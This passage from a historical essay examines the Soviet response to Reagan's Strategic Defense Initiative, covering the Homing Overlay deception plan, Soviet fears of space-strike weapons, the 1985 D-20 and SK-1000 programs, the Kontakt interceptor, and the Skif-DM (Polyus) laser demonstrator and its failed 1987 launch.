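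Not all intelligence officers shared the alarm. V. Shlykov, a department head in the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence agency, recalled that "nobody considered a practical response to the Star Wars program." That cannot be true of the whole government, given the programs it approved in 1985, but it may be true of his own part of it. Yonas does not say which of the warnings to Gorbachev, if any, came from spies. Most of what he quotes could have come from an industrial ministry with access to American newspapers and congressional testimony.

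### The Homing Overlay deception plan

Another possible source of the exaggeration was the United States. In August 1993 The New York Times reported that SDI officials had run a program to feed Moscow false information. In the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four unnamed former officials said that the program included a rigged missile test in 1984, also misled Congress, and helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response.

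The test belonged to the Homing Overlay Experiment, which the Army had started planning in 1976, well before SDI. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Spencer, Walter et al., 1994), GAO's report of a congressional inquiry into the affair, describes how it worked. The Army launched a target resembling a Soviet warhead from California and an interceptor from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. The interceptor was supposed to find and follow the target with a heat sensor, then ram it. The Army tried this four times in 1983 and 1984, and the first three attempts failed. The fourth, on 10 June 1984, was the first demonstration that an interceptor could destroy a ballistic missile's warhead without a nuclear explosion.

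The anonymous officials said that the fourth hit was a trick. They said the target carried a radio beacon and the interceptor a receiver, so the interceptor did not need its heat sensor to find the target. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* repeats this account with some skepticism. The Independent's *Test inquiry* (1993) reported that Defense Secretary Les Aspin ordered an investigation and that Weinberger, who was defense secretary in 1984, denied the charge. Army officials also denied it, but Aviation Week (1993) reported that they admitted outsiders could have misread some of what they did.

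GAO's inquiry confirmed that the Defense Department had planned to make near misses look like hits, to influence Moscow's view of American missile defenses, but it rejected the story about the fourth test. The plan was in force for the first two tests, though it did not affect their outcomes, and the department dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterwards but did not interfere with the interceptor.

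GAO's investigators concluded that the interceptor really had hit the target in the June 1984 test. The interceptor had steered by its own heat sensor, not by a beacon, and the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. However, the Army had made the target easier to see in infrared light. GAO thought this was reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform, but the Defense Department had not told Congress about this step or the deception plan.

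None of this shows that Moscow was fooled. The plan never produced a fake success, so anyone following the tests saw three failures and a real hit. GAO investigated five questions about the plan, the equipment and what the Pentagon reported, but it did not examine Soviet reactions. The claim about tens of billions of dollars comes from unnamed Americans who had no evident way of knowing why Moscow spent its money. The timing also weakens the claim, since Podvig finds that internal Soviet estimates did not specifically consider SDI's effects until about 1985, after the Army had dropped the plan.

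Other American deceptions may have worked better. Yonas points to Project Farewell, in which the CIA passed faulty technical information to Soviet buyers and spies, and suggests that it may have prompted some of the panicky advice to Gorbachev. He offers this as speculation and names no SDI document that Moscow obtained this way. In 2014 George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, told Yonas that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a working SDI technology. If Shultz was right, Gorbachev was badly mistaken, but this doesn't prove that the Americans had planned to deceive him.

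American leaders also exaggerated in public. Yonas quotes Reagan's claim that his scientists thought a shield could be ready to deploy "within a very few years." Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, thought the claim was a vast exaggeration that must have confirmed Gorbachev's worst fears.

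## The fear of weapons that strike the ground from space

Westwick thinks Moscow responded to SDI, even if Soviet physicists doubted that the shield would work, because Soviet officials also feared the program as a new means of attack. A laser powerful enough to destroy a rising missile might also burn targets on the ground. Attacking would be easier than defending, because an attacker can choose the time and the targets and does not need to hit them all, whereas a defender has to hit hundreds of missiles within minutes, whenever the enemy launches them.

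Some American critics thought the same. Robert English of the Committee for National Security thought SDI's offensive uses might be feasible long before the defensive ones, according to *President Reagan's Foolish Strategic Offense Initiative* (Patent, 1986), a column in Harvard's student newspaper.

Soviet officials disliked the program's official name and spoke of "space-strike weapons" instead. According to Westwick, the Soviet military coined the term to cover devices in orbit that could hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight.

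### How the idea reached Gorbachev

People in both countries had thought about attacking the ground from orbit before SDI. Podvig notes that a Soviet decree of 1976 ordered a study of weapons for combat "in space and from space." In July 1982 the American bomb designer Edward Teller wrote to Reagan that beam weapons overhead could devastate civilian and military equipment across large areas of enemy territory. In September 1983, within six months of Reagan's speech, a newspaper article, *Developing ‘death ray’ from space*, quoted a claim that particle beams could destroy 30,000 to 90,000 ground targets within 30 minutes. But the atmosphere would stop any practical particle beam fired from orbit. Podvig (2013) thinks that SDI's reliance on space-based parts convinced Soviet leaders that their existing worries about the American military space program were justified.

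The Committee of Soviet Scientists was thinking of a first strike when it warned of attacks from space in its 1983 draft. Its 1984 report explained that beams arrive almost at once, so an attacker could use them to blind command centers and disrupt communications before completing the attack with nuclear missiles.

Westwick names Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff as one of the main believers in this threat. Chervov headed a department that helped prepare the final form of arms control documents, so his views could directly influence Soviet negotiating positions. Another general, G. G. Batenin, told a disarmament meeting in Italy in April 1986 that an attack from space "could come in nanoseconds." This was an exaggeration, since even light takes about 3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers. But nobody could react in 3 milliseconds, and Andropov had already been alarmed by the six minutes'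 warning he expected from the Pershing II.

Gorbachev told Reagan in a private letter of 10 June 1985 (published online by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation under the title *Cold War*) that people in Washington talked about missile defense but were really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" to put in space, no less dangerous than nuclear weapons. He saw no difference between using missiles and using lasers for a disarming first strike, except that lasers could carry it out almost instantly. This went further than his scientists' report and overstated the threat, because a laser cannot destroy a missile inside its silo.

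He also told Reagan that neither side would rely on assurances of good intentions. He wrote that governments evaluate a weapon "by its capabilities, but not by public statements regarding its mission."

If Gorbachev had applied that rule strictly, he would have waited. SDI had no weapon in orbit whose capabilities anyone could evaluate, and even two years later the best chemical lasers had about a hundredth of the power they needed. Gorbachev was judging a capability that the United States might have in ten or twenty years, and he expected it largely because Reagan had announced it. In effect, he believed American claims about how powerful the program would be but not about its purpose. He came close to admitting this when he called the start of work destabilizing "regardless even of its final results" and argued that "the very announcement" of such a program contradicted the ABM Treaty.

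### What a laser in orbit could do

Westwick gives the example of an orbiting 25-megawatt laser that can deliver a kilojoule per square centimeter to a missile. Suppose that it emits light at 3.8 micrometers, as a chemical laser fueled with deuterium and fluorine does, and that a perfect mirror 10 meters across aims the light at a target 1,000 kilometers away. Even a perfect mirror cannot stop a beam from spreading. The radius of the bright central spot is

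r = 1.22 × λ × R / D

where λ is the wavelength, R the distance and D the diameter of the mirror. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The radius is 1.22 × 0.0000038 × 1,000,000 / 10 = 0.464 meters.
2. The area of the spot is π × 0.464², or about 0.675 square meters, which is 6,750 square centimeters.
3. About 84 percent of the light falls inside this spot, or 21 megawatts.
4. Each square centimeter therefore receives on average 21,000,000 / 6,750, or about 3,100 watts.
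5. A watt is a joule per second, so a kilojoule takes 1,000 / 3,100, or about a third of a second.

The time grows with the square of the distance, so at 2,000 kilometers it would be about 1.3 seconds.

Patent writes that burning through an unprotected missile takes about 120 times as much energy as igniting typical construction materials. At that ratio, the beam would need about 3 thousandths of a second to start each fire, or about 3 hundredths if ignition takes ten times as much energy as that ratio implies.

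Estimates of the total damage differed widely. Patent reports 70 to 80 fires a second from one laser station. *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, says that a system able to defend against the 1,400 Soviet long-range missiles could start more than a million fires in 12 hours, compared with the 6,400 a day that the whole United States normally has. That is about 23 fires a second for the entire system, less than a third of Patent's figure for a single station.

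All these figures apply only if the light reaches the ground. Air absorbs many of the wavelengths proposed for space lasers, including much of the light from lasers that burn ordinary hydrogen with fluorine. Light at 3.8 micrometers gets through clear air fairly well. The beam of a ground-based laser reflected off mirrors in orbit would too, since a beam that can go up through the air can also come back down.

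Clouds would weaken either beam, but English pointed out that an attacker could wait for good weather. The Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) replied that waiting would be ridiculous once a war with fast missiles had begun. That is true, but Moscow was worried about a surprise attack, which the attacker could delay until the weather was good.

Launching the lasers would be a bigger problem. Satellites keep moving, so a defender needs 10 or 20 times as many lasers in orbit as it will use in battle. The Los Angeles Times article says the smallest designs would have 100 platforms or more. The Heritage Foundation thought the cost of an offensive system would be "astronomical," while the Los Angeles Times article says offensive uses would add little to the cost of a defensive one. Both could be right, because a government is unlikely to launch such a fleet just to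 burn cities but could use it that way after launching it for defense.

This laser would also have to fire continuously for about five years to emit as much energy as a one-megaton nuclear weapon releases. It could do comparable damage only by starting fires that spread through the city's combustible material.

### What American analysts found

Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, analysts at the think tank R&D Associates, examined this possibility in a report dated 28 May 1985, thirteen days before Gorbachev's letter. Both belonged firmly to the nuclear establishment. Latter had written a book with Teller and introduced the idea of putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile.

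Westwick describes a calculation of how much heat a given number of laser satellites could deliver to an area on the ground, allowing for atmospheric turbulence and beam spreading. It included people's clothing among the flammable materials. According to the calculation, the cities would almost certainly burn to the ground. A Soviet laser system good enough for missile defense could burn an American city in minutes and the whole country in minutes to hours. The United States could deter this only by threatening to retaliate, so a program intended to replace deterrence might recreate it with lasers.

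The study was preliminary. The Heritage Foundation points out that it was seven pages long, that Latter and Martinelli warned that almost every statement in it needed further study, and that they did not compare the cost of lasers with that of other weapons. The Reagan administration did not respond to it publicly.

American officials began to take the subject more seriously after the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Gorbachev dwelt on it. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, told Shultz that the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced." In March 1986 the physicists Richard Garwin, Richard Muller and Charles Townes, from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, briefed the State Department. Townes had shared the 1964 Nobel Prize with Basov, the founder of the Soviet laser weapons program.

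The physicists thought that space-strike weapons were technically feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. They judged lasers inefficient for starting fires and useless against missile silos, and considered aircraft and submarines in port more likely targets. Perhaps the most potent use was to blind soldiers or civilians over large areas, which troubled two people who reviewed the briefing paper. These judgments do not flatly contradict Latter and Martinelli, who had asked whether lasers could burn a city but not whether a bomb would be more effective.

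### Why American assurances failed

Shultz had suggested that the United States might negotiate limits on space-strike weapons and still keep SDI. The Academy's physicists saw no reason to negotiate such limits, because American officials could credibly say that SDI had no offensive purpose. Reagan had written to Gorbachev in November 1985 that the United States had "no intention" of using the program to gain an advantage. At Reykjavik he added that no weapon was faster, more reliable or more effective than a ballistic missile.

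Gorbachev had said in advance that he would not accept assurances about intentions. A president could give such assurances without meaning them, and even a sincere president could not bind his successors.

The comparison with ballistic missiles was a better argument, but it worked only if Soviet planners ranked weapons by how much they could destroy. Westwick suggests why they might not, with a scenario in which a small nuclear explosion in high orbit sends a beam of microwaves at Moscow and wrecks the electronics across an area larger than the city. Destroying New York in return would be hard to justify. A weapon that does less damage may therefore be more tempting to use, and the threat of nuclear retaliation may not deter its use.

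The argument also depended on both sides keeping their missiles. The Los Angeles Times article says that the offensive role of space weapons was small in a world with tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but would look far more important if most of the warheads disappeared, as Reagan wanted.

Some of SDI's supporters made the assurances harder to believe. The Heritage Foundation subtitled its paper "A Shield, Not a Sword," but recommended exploring high-energy lasers, including lasers in low orbit, as battlefield weapons against a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

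A treaty limit would have been more convincing than a promise, since Washington would have given up little by accepting one if it really had no offensive plans. Westwick suggests that the two countries could have clarified whether beam weapons counted as weapons of mass destruction, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans from orbit. Before SDI, the United States had said that most particle-beam weapons would not. Negotiators could also have tried to limit lasers to wavelengths that the atmosphere blocks, which could still hit missiles above it but could not reach the ground.

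### Sincere fear or negotiating label

Westwick shows that Soviet officials talked about attacks from space. It is harder to tell how many believed the threat was real, because most of his evidence comes from statements to foreigners. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan, Batenin spoke at an international meeting, and the scientists published their 1984 report. Even the 1983 draft comes from the papers of an American physicist, Hans Bethe.

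The main exception is Westwick's 2006 interview with the laser scientist Zarubin, who said that the "hotheads" at TsNIIMash believed in the offensive threat. Zarubin had no apparent reason to exaggerate. TsNIIMash belonged to the same ministry as Energia, which had designed a space station to strike targets on the ground. Engineers who had worked on such a weapon may have found it easy to believe that the Americans were building one. Their ministry also stood to gain from the belief.

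Soviet officials seem to have used the term "space-strike weapons" partly as a negotiating label. The CIA's *Soviet Proposals to Restrict SDI Activities* (1986) records that at the 1985 arms talks they defined the term as all weapons based in space, plus any on land, at sea or in the air that could hit objects in orbit. This definition included orbiting interceptors that could hit only missiles. Podvig, however, says that the Soviet Union traditionally used the term for systems designed to attack the earth from space. The negotiators had extended the name for the most frightening weapons to everything in orbit that they wanted to stop.

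The Soviet negotiators' definition of "attack space weapons" also covered some Soviet projects. Gorbachev told Reagan in his letter that the Soviet Union was not developing such weapons. By that definition his claim was false, because Soviet engineers had been working since 1976 on Skif, a spacecraft meant to attack satellites with a laser. Five weeks after the letter, his government approved a program that included studies of weapons for striking the ground from space.

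In public, Gorbachev used the term "space-strike weapons" for SDI in general. Shortly before the Geneva summit, he promised a group of Nobel laureates that he would find "an effective answer" to such weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Sees ‘Star Wars’ Causing Tensions to Soar*. He told them the dangers included worldwide instability and an American bid for superiority.

In the spring of 1986 Soviet negotiators proposed a separate ban on space-based weapons that could hit targets in the air or on the ground. CIA analysts thought this was mostly repackaging, because the new proposals together covered everything in the earlier one, though the separate ban could also mean that Moscow cared about such weapons in their own right. The analysts also noted that the Soviet terms would halt SDI's space-based weapons at the stage of building models but let both countries continue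 research on ground-based missile defense, in which the Soviet Union was relatively strong.

Gorbachev was still warning about strikes on the ground at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Westwick sees his persistence as evidence of real fear, and notes that Moscow backed down in 1989, around the time SDI turned from beam weapons to small interceptors that could not threaten the ground. The timing fits only loosely, because SDI's managers had put beam weapons off to a later phase from 1986 and did not choose the small interceptors, called Brilliant Pebbles, until 1990.

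Soviet military planning fits the older fear, that a shield would weaken retaliation after a first strike, better than it fits the fear of attack from orbit. The countermeasures Podvig found in the Kataev papers include faster-burning missiles, decoys and anti-satellite weapons, but he lists no project to protect cities, airfields or ports from beams. This evidence is not decisive, because anti-satellite weapons would also have helped against lasers aimed at the ground. Still, it seems likely that some officers and engineers sincerely feared an attack from orbit, and that diplomats found their language useful for making a defensive program sound aggressive.

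A General Staff assessment written only for Soviet readers would be better evidence, but neither Westwick nor Podvig cites one that treats attack from orbit as a separate danger. Washington could have learned more at the time by trying Shultz's idea of offering to ban space weapons that strike the ground while keeping the rest of SDI. Moscow would have had reason to accept if it mainly feared those weapons, and to refuse if it mainly wanted to stop the missile shield.

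## The 1985 program to match SDI and the Skif spacecraft

The Soviet government made its largest decision about SDI on 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office and more than two years after Reagan's speech. The party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a joint decree approving long-term research and development on a missile defense with layers on the ground and in space. Podvig, who reconstructed the decree from the Kataev papers, considers it arguably the high point of the Soviet reaction. It was also the closest Moscow came to a symmetric response, in which it would answer SDI with a similar defense.

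The decree ordered only "a technical and technological base" for a shield, to be created by 1995 in case the country needed to deploy one. Reagan's directive of January 1984 had been similarly cautious. The 1995 deadline was about five years before the Velikhov commission thought anyone might deploy prototype beam weapons. Either the drafters were more optimistic than the commission, or by a "base" they meant something less than a prototype.

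By the summer of 1985 SDI had grown from a speech into a program with an office, a manager and its own budget, which the administration wanted to more than double. Podvig also points to the open debate in Washington over whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement that capped both sides' long-range missiles and bombers. The debate strengthened an impression already common in Moscow that arms control as a whole was falling apart, and this made a confrontational program easier to approve.

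### What the decree contained

The decree created two large programs. The Ministry of Radio Industry, which had traditionally worked on missile defense and early warning, ran D-20, which covered ground-based defenses. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran SK-1000, which covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The table lists the main projects that Podvig identifies, with their schedules as of 1985.

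| Project | Program | Purpose | Origin | Schedule in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | D-20 | Defense of the Moscow region | Approval in 1978 | Ready for tests in 1987 |
| A-235 | D-20 | Defense of main administrative centers and military sites | Approval in 1978 | Draft design by 1988 |
| S-550 | D-20 | Short-range defense of especially important sites | Grew out of S-225, begun in the early 1960s | Flight tests in 1990, deployment in 1992 |
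| Sambo | D-20 | Last-moment defense of missile silos | Unclear | Prototype in 1987, tests in 1989 |
| Skif | SK-1000 | Laser satellite to attack other satellites | 1976 | First flight as early as 1986, with a mock-up |
| Kaskad | SK-1000 | Satellite carrying interceptors to attack other satellites | 1976 | Unclear |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Anti-satellite interceptor launched by a converted long-range missile | New | Flight tests in 1987 |
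| Kamin | SK-1000 | Space mines | New | Draft design in 1989, flight tests in 1992 |

Both development projects that Podvig identifies as new were anti-satellite weapons. The targets for this part of SK-1000 included the satellites that a future American shield would need, so the clearest additions in a program that copied SDI were weapons for attacking the American system. Other parts of SK-1000 resembled SDI, including research on beam weapons to hit missiles in the boost phase and warheads in space, but most of this work consisted of studies due between 1987 and 1989.

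### D-20 and the defense of Moscow

The core of D-20 was A-135, the replacement for the existing defense around Moscow. The government had approved A-135 five years before Reagan's speech, and the ABM Treaty allowed it. According to the Kataev papers, its designers expected A-135 to stop up to 35 of the 108 Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to deploy, and A-235 to stop up to 80. Those missiles were already arriving in West Germany, and SDI made no difference to these estimates.

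Some of the other projects could not have progressed far without breaking the treaty. A-235 was supposed to defend several centers, and S-550 was to be mobile, or at least movable. Design work did not break the treaty, but the flight tests planned for 1990 might have.

Sambo, the strangest of the ground-based projects, apparently would have destroyed a warhead with metal rods just above the silo it was about to hit. Hitting a warhead that close is relatively easy, because the defender knows where it is going and the atmosphere has already stripped away the light decoys. But the silo must survive a nearby nuclear explosion. American engineers were discussing a similar idea called Swarmjet. About a year after the decree, a two-layer system called Mozyr, which used conventional explosives, absorbed or replaced Sambo.

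D-20 had strong political support until early 1987. Gorbachev visited the construction site of the Moscow system's main radar that February, and engineers first flight-tested the system's interceptors at Sary-Shagan in March. Builders finished the radar in October, but the military insisted it needed more work. The system entered "experimental service" in December 1989, and crews installed the interceptors around Moscow between 1990 and 1992.

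Podvig finds that the work slowed considerably from 1987. New estimates showed that such defenses could do much less than their supporters had promised in 1985, and the military had set performance requirements that engineers could not meet. The coming agreement on medium-range missiles would also eliminate the Pershings, and countering them was a key purpose of the system. Moscow lost interest in its own version while the United States was still spending more than $3 billion a year on SDI.

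### SK-1000 and the space budget

SK-1000 was far larger than D-20, mainly because the ministry included not only weapons but nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project under way: the Energia heavy rocket, the Buran space shuttle, the Mir space station, and satellites for reconnaissance, communications and navigation. A finance official could no longer delay a navigation satellite without also delaying part of the response to SDI. Podvig thinks the industry probably saw the program as a way to get more reliable access to resources.

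According to an estimate in the Kataev papers, Soviet planners expected a later group of anti-satellite and space-surveillance projects to cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000. If both figures are right, they expected SK-1000 to cost more than five times as much as D-20. Podvig warns that Soviet military cost data are very unreliable, and he prefers to judge a program's size by what engineers tested and deployed.

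The price of SK-1000 is a poor measure of what Moscow spent because of SDI, since the ministry included Buran in the program, and Buran was a response to the American space shuttle. In Smithsonian magazine's *Soviet Star Wars*, the space historian Asif Siddiqi explains that Soviet officials could not see an economic reason for the shuttle and concluded that it must have a hidden military one, such as carrying large weapons into orbit or bombing Moscow. They built a near copy, which flew once, in November 1988.

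American officials had likewise assembled the first SDI budget mostly from older programs. Anyone comparing the two programs by their official totals would have greatly overestimated how much new work either government had started.

### What the ministries gained

Podvig describes the defense industry as much more enthusiastic about SDI than political and military leaders were. His evidence includes 2002 interviews with two chief designers. One of them, A. I. Savin, had run the Kometa bureau since 1960, so he was in charge when it rejected a full-scale shield as impractical in the 1970s. An engineer could doubt that a complete shield would work and still welcome money to research it.

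The ministries were also competing with each other. The first Soviet anti-satellite weapon, IS, had come mainly from a design bureau in the Ministry of Radio Industry. Naryad-V used much the same concept, but the Ministry of General Machine Building controlled the whole project. It gave the ministry a weapon in its rival's field and a new use for the SS-19 missile, which it already produced. Naryad-V may still have been worth building, because it could reach much higher orbits than IS, but military need was not the only reason to propose it.

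Nikolai Mikhailov, who ran the missile-defense center Vympel from 1987 and later became a deputy defense minister, recalled that the two ministries steered "two exceptionally ambitious programs" through every stage of approval, and that in most areas these programs repeated the main features of the American ones (quoted in Gruntman 2015, *Laser space battle station Polyus*). He blamed the leaders for letting themselves be drawn into a senseless competition. Mikhailov was writing with hindsight, but he came from the missile-defense industry and had little reason to exaggerate the industry's influence.

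The leaders could have refused, but according to Podvig those who distrusted missile defenses had no workable alternative to offer. The industry proposed specific projects, with responsible ministries and delivery dates. Its critics argued in general terms that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield more cheaply, but the military and industry did not turn that argument into a full program until 1986 and 1987. The other alternative was an agreement with the United States, but in July 1985 Gorbachev and Reagan were still four months from their first meeting.

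The wording of the decree made approval easier. Gorbachev only had to agree that the country should be ready in ten years, which was hard to oppose while the United States was doing the same. He did not have to decide whether a shield would work or whether to leave the ABM Treaty. But Podvig cites no record of the discussion before the decree, so Gorbachev may have needed little persuading. His June letter to Reagan suggests that he was seriously worried about American weapons in space.

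### Kontakt: a response to a test

Eight months earlier, on 27 November 1984, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers had approved another space weapon for a different reason. This was Kontakt, a rocket that a modified MiG-31 fighter would launch at satellites in low orbits, up to about 600 kilometers high.

The model was the American F-15 missile that had worried Andropov in 1983. The U.S. Air Force first launched it on 21 January 1984, aiming at a point in space with no target, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards flight test history* (2017). In the second test, the Air Force aimed the missile at a star. Podvig and the aviation site skytrailer.nl date this test to 13 November, two weeks before the Soviet decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can* dates it to 2 November and adds that the Air Force considered it only a partial success.

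The second test probably did not start the project, even though it came only two weeks before the decision. A decision at this level needed proposals and agreement among several organizations, which would normally take longer. The first test in January or the American program as a whole is a more likely trigger, though the November test may have contributed to the final approval. Either way, Podvig sees little doubt that Kontakt was a direct response to the American missile.

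The industry justified Kontakt with what Podvig calls a proven argument, that the Soviet Union had to develop the same kinds of systems as the United States, rather than presenting it as an answer to SDI. Even later, when officials promoted several other anti-satellite weapons as defenses against SDI, they kept Kontakt in a separate category. SDI was the more fashionable justification by then, but Kontakt's sponsors did not need it because they could point to an American weapon that had already flown.

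The project was also hard to reconcile with Andropov's draft treaty of August 1983, which would have banned new anti-satellite weapons. Designing Kontakt did not break his moratorium, but it meant Moscow was preparing a weapon in case the moratorium ended.

In September 1985 the American missile destroyed a satellite, and later that year Congress halted further tests against satellites. The Soviet Union did not suspend Kontakt, even though an American test had helped start the program. Podvig finds that work on it continued until at least 1989. One explanation is that the American missile still existed and Congress could allow tests again. Another is that the designers had no reason to propose cancelling the program once they had money and a schedule.

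It is uncertain how far testing got. Podvig thinks that some elements may have been tested as early as 1985 but that the interceptor never flew. The Space Review's *Burevestnik* mentions reports of test flights with the missile in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but not against satellites. A former MiG test pilot claims that the missile homed in on Soviet satellites, then missed on purpose and destroyed itself so that the Americans would not notice. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) says it is unclear whether such tests ever happened.

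### Skif and the missing laser

Skif (Russian for "Scythian") is the best documented of the SK-1000 weapons. It began with the 1976 decree on space weapons. Gruntman quotes a Russian account that accuses the officials behind the decree of violating the ABM Treaty, which they had helped negotiate four years earlier. That accusation is too harsh, because the decree only ordered a study of whether such weapons were possible. But the Energia bureau's original plan to shoot down missiles from orbit did conflict with the treaty. The bureau wanted to build the laser station around a Salyut space station, where two cosmonauts could stay for up to a week.

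The Ministry of Defense soon decided that Soviet technology was not up to this. It told the designers to work on weapons against American missile-defense satellites instead, although, as Smithsonian magazine points out, the United States had no such satellites and had not approved any. This was years before SDI was announced, so the 1983 speech must have looked to some Soviet planners like confirmation that the United States intended to build the system they were already preparing to fight.

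By 1984 Skif still had no hardware, because no one had a suitable laser. The Astrofizika bureau was developing one, but the laser and its power supply were too large and heavy for any existing rocket. On 27 August 1984 the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered, as a temporary solution, a demonstration craft called Skif-D that would carry a carbon dioxide laser of about 1 megawatt. Engineers had already tested this laser aboard an Il-76 transport plane. The government approved the plan on 24 December and gave the engineers until 1986 to choose the type of laser for the eventual weapon.

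Historians disagree about whether SDI caused this change. Smithsonian magazine calls Reagan's speech a "kick in the pants" for the Soviet space weapons program and says money for flight hardware followed. Podvig finds no direct evidence of a link. He thinks the most likely reason was that the Energia rocket, which could lift about 95 tons, was nearly ready and made a heavy laser satellite possible for the first time. He accepts that SDI made it easier to lobby for such projects. The ministry's order came 17 months after the speech, which fits his explanation better, since a government alarmed by the speech would probably have acted sooner.

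The substitute laser was not a strong weapon. The earlier calculation for a 25-megawatt laser with a perfect 10-meter mirror gave a third of a second to deliver a kilojoule per square centimeter at 1,000 kilometers. The same method can be applied to the Skif-D laser:

1. Its power was 1 megawatt, so it would take 25 times as long for a spot of the same size.
2. A carbon dioxide laser normally emits light at 10.6 micrometers instead of 3.8, which makes the spot 2.8 times as wide and its area 7.8 times as large.
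3. Together these make the laser about 195 times slower, so it would need about a minute.

Skif was only about 4 meters wide, so it could not have carried a rigid 10-meter mirror. But the size of the laser's spot depends on distance divided by mirror width, so a 1-meter mirror at 100 kilometers would produce the same spot as a 10-meter mirror at 1,000 kilometers. A laser that needs a minute per target would be too slow to stop hundreds of missiles that each burn for only a few minutes. It might work against a satellite, which follows a predictable path and has delicate solar panels and sensors.

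Podvig writes that Skif's laser was not of a kind that could serve in anti-satellite missions, while Smithsonian magazine says the finished craft would have had enough energy to destroy a satellite in low orbit. Whether the laser could have destroyed a satellite depends on how close the craft could get and how accurately it could hold its aim, and no flight tested either.

### From demonstrator to mock-up

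At the end of 1984, the plan was to fly Skif-D by late 1987. The July 1985 decisions required a flight as early as 1986, even though the laser could not be ready by then. The designers therefore had to prepare a mock-up, called Skif-DM, with little working equipment aboard.

The Energia rocket's launch schedule also contributed to the acceleration of Skif. According to Smithsonian magazine, Buran was running late, which left the rocket without a payload for its first flight. Its builders were considering a dummy weight when the Skif designers offered their own craft. Podvig describes the acceleration as an order from above, accompanied by a decision to launch the rocket earlier. Both accounts can be true, because the industry had written the proposals that the government approved.

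Podvig attributes the hurry to the industry's wish to show that it could build complex systems in space, which would justify the rest of the program. If he is right, Skif-DM was meant mainly to persuade the leadership in Moscow. It could not have shown whether a laser in orbit would work, but a successful flight of the largest Soviet spacecraft would have made it easier for the industry to request more money.

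More than 70 firms worked on Skif at one point, and managers accepted almost no excuses for delay. Engineers reused parts from Buran and from a cancelled military space station. The finished craft was 37 meters long and weighed about 80 tons, and by the fall of 1986 it was largely complete. It had also become more than a dummy weight. The designers had added equipment for two experiments:

- Skif-DM would release targets, including inflatable balloons that imitated enemy satellites, and track them with a radar and a low-power laser.
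- It would release gas through a special exhaust system. A gas laser produces a stream of hot exhaust that pushes the spacecraft around and spoils its aim, so the engineers had designed deflectors to cancel the push.

The real laser would release carbon dioxide, but for the second experiment the engineers replaced it with xenon and krypton, because American analysts who detected a large cloud of carbon dioxide might guess the purpose. The substitute gases would interact with the upper atmosphere and make the test look like civilian geophysics.

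Technicians painted two public names on the craft, "Polyus" (Pole) and "Mir-2." Mir-2 was a civilian space station that the Energia bureau's leaders hoped to build. *Barbarian in space* (Day and Kennedy, 2023) suggests that the name might have been a cover story, an ironic joke or advertising. The historian Konstantin Lantratov, whose research is the basis for most accounts of Skif, leans toward advertising for the bureau's next project.

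### The cancelled experiments and the launch

The launch slipped from the fall of 1986 into 1987, partly because workers had to modify the launch pad for such a heavy rocket. The delay put the launch after the October 1986 Reykjavik summit, where Gorbachev and Reagan argued over testing missile defenses in space. A Soviet test of weapon parts in orbit would now undermine Gorbachev's position.

In February 1987 the commission in charge of the flight cancelled everything that might look like a weapons test, including the release and tracking of targets and the gas experiment. Podvig thinks the talks with the United States were probably the reason. Smithsonian magazine dates the restrictions to January and attributes them to Gorbachev's allies in the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. Officials ordered engineers to remove some of the targets while the craft stood on the launch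 pad, but dropped the order when the engineers explained the danger of working next to a fueled rocket.

On 26 February the Central Committee discussed what kinds of tests in space the two countries should allow. Until it decided, any flight of Skif-DM was politically risky, even without the experiments. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment.

Gorbachev visited the launch site at Baikonur in May, a few days before the flight. Boris Gubanov, the rocket's chief designer, urged him to stay and watch. According to Gruntman, Lev Zaikov, a senior party official traveling with Gorbachev, lost patience and explained why Gorbachev could not stay. If the rocket failed, the world would say that even the General Secretary had been unable to help, and if it succeeded, people would accuse him of stepping up the arms race.

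The Energia rocket lifted off on the evening of 15 May 1987 and worked perfectly. Skif-DM was supposed to finish the climb by gaining another 60 meters per second with its own engines. The designers had mounted the craft backwards to protect the control section from the rocket's vibration, so it first had to turn 180 degrees. Because of a software error, it did not stop turning. When the engines fired, they pushed it in the wrong direction, and it fell back into the atmosphere and broke up over the Pacific.

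TASS announced the flight as the first test of a new rocket and blamed the payload's loss on its on-board systems, according to the release reproduced in *The Polyus's flight*. Time's *Space* gave American readers a similar account, describing the launch as a Soviet triumph with an unexpected glitch. Soviet film usually showed the rocket from an angle that almost hid the large black cylinder on its side, as epizodyspace.ru's *Суперпушка* (2003) notes.

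### Why Skif-DM was not a laser weapon

Many later accounts describe the lost spacecraft as an armed battle station. Arms Control Wonk's *Polyus Skif* quotes one from New Scientist, in which the space writer James Oberg reported a belief that the spacecraft carried a working particle beam and a prototype laser for destroying satellites.

Neither part of this matches the more detailed histories, which describe no particle beam on Skif at any stage. The only laser aboard Skif-DM was a low-power one for tracking targets, and the commission had cancelled the experiment that would have used it. The 1-megawatt laser was first due to fly on the second Skif-D mission, planned for 1988, and even that was a substitute for the laser the final weapon would need. The Skif historians Dwayne Day and Robert Kennedy call the craft "a prototype of a prototype laser system" in The Space Review's *Plagiarism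 in several space history articles*.

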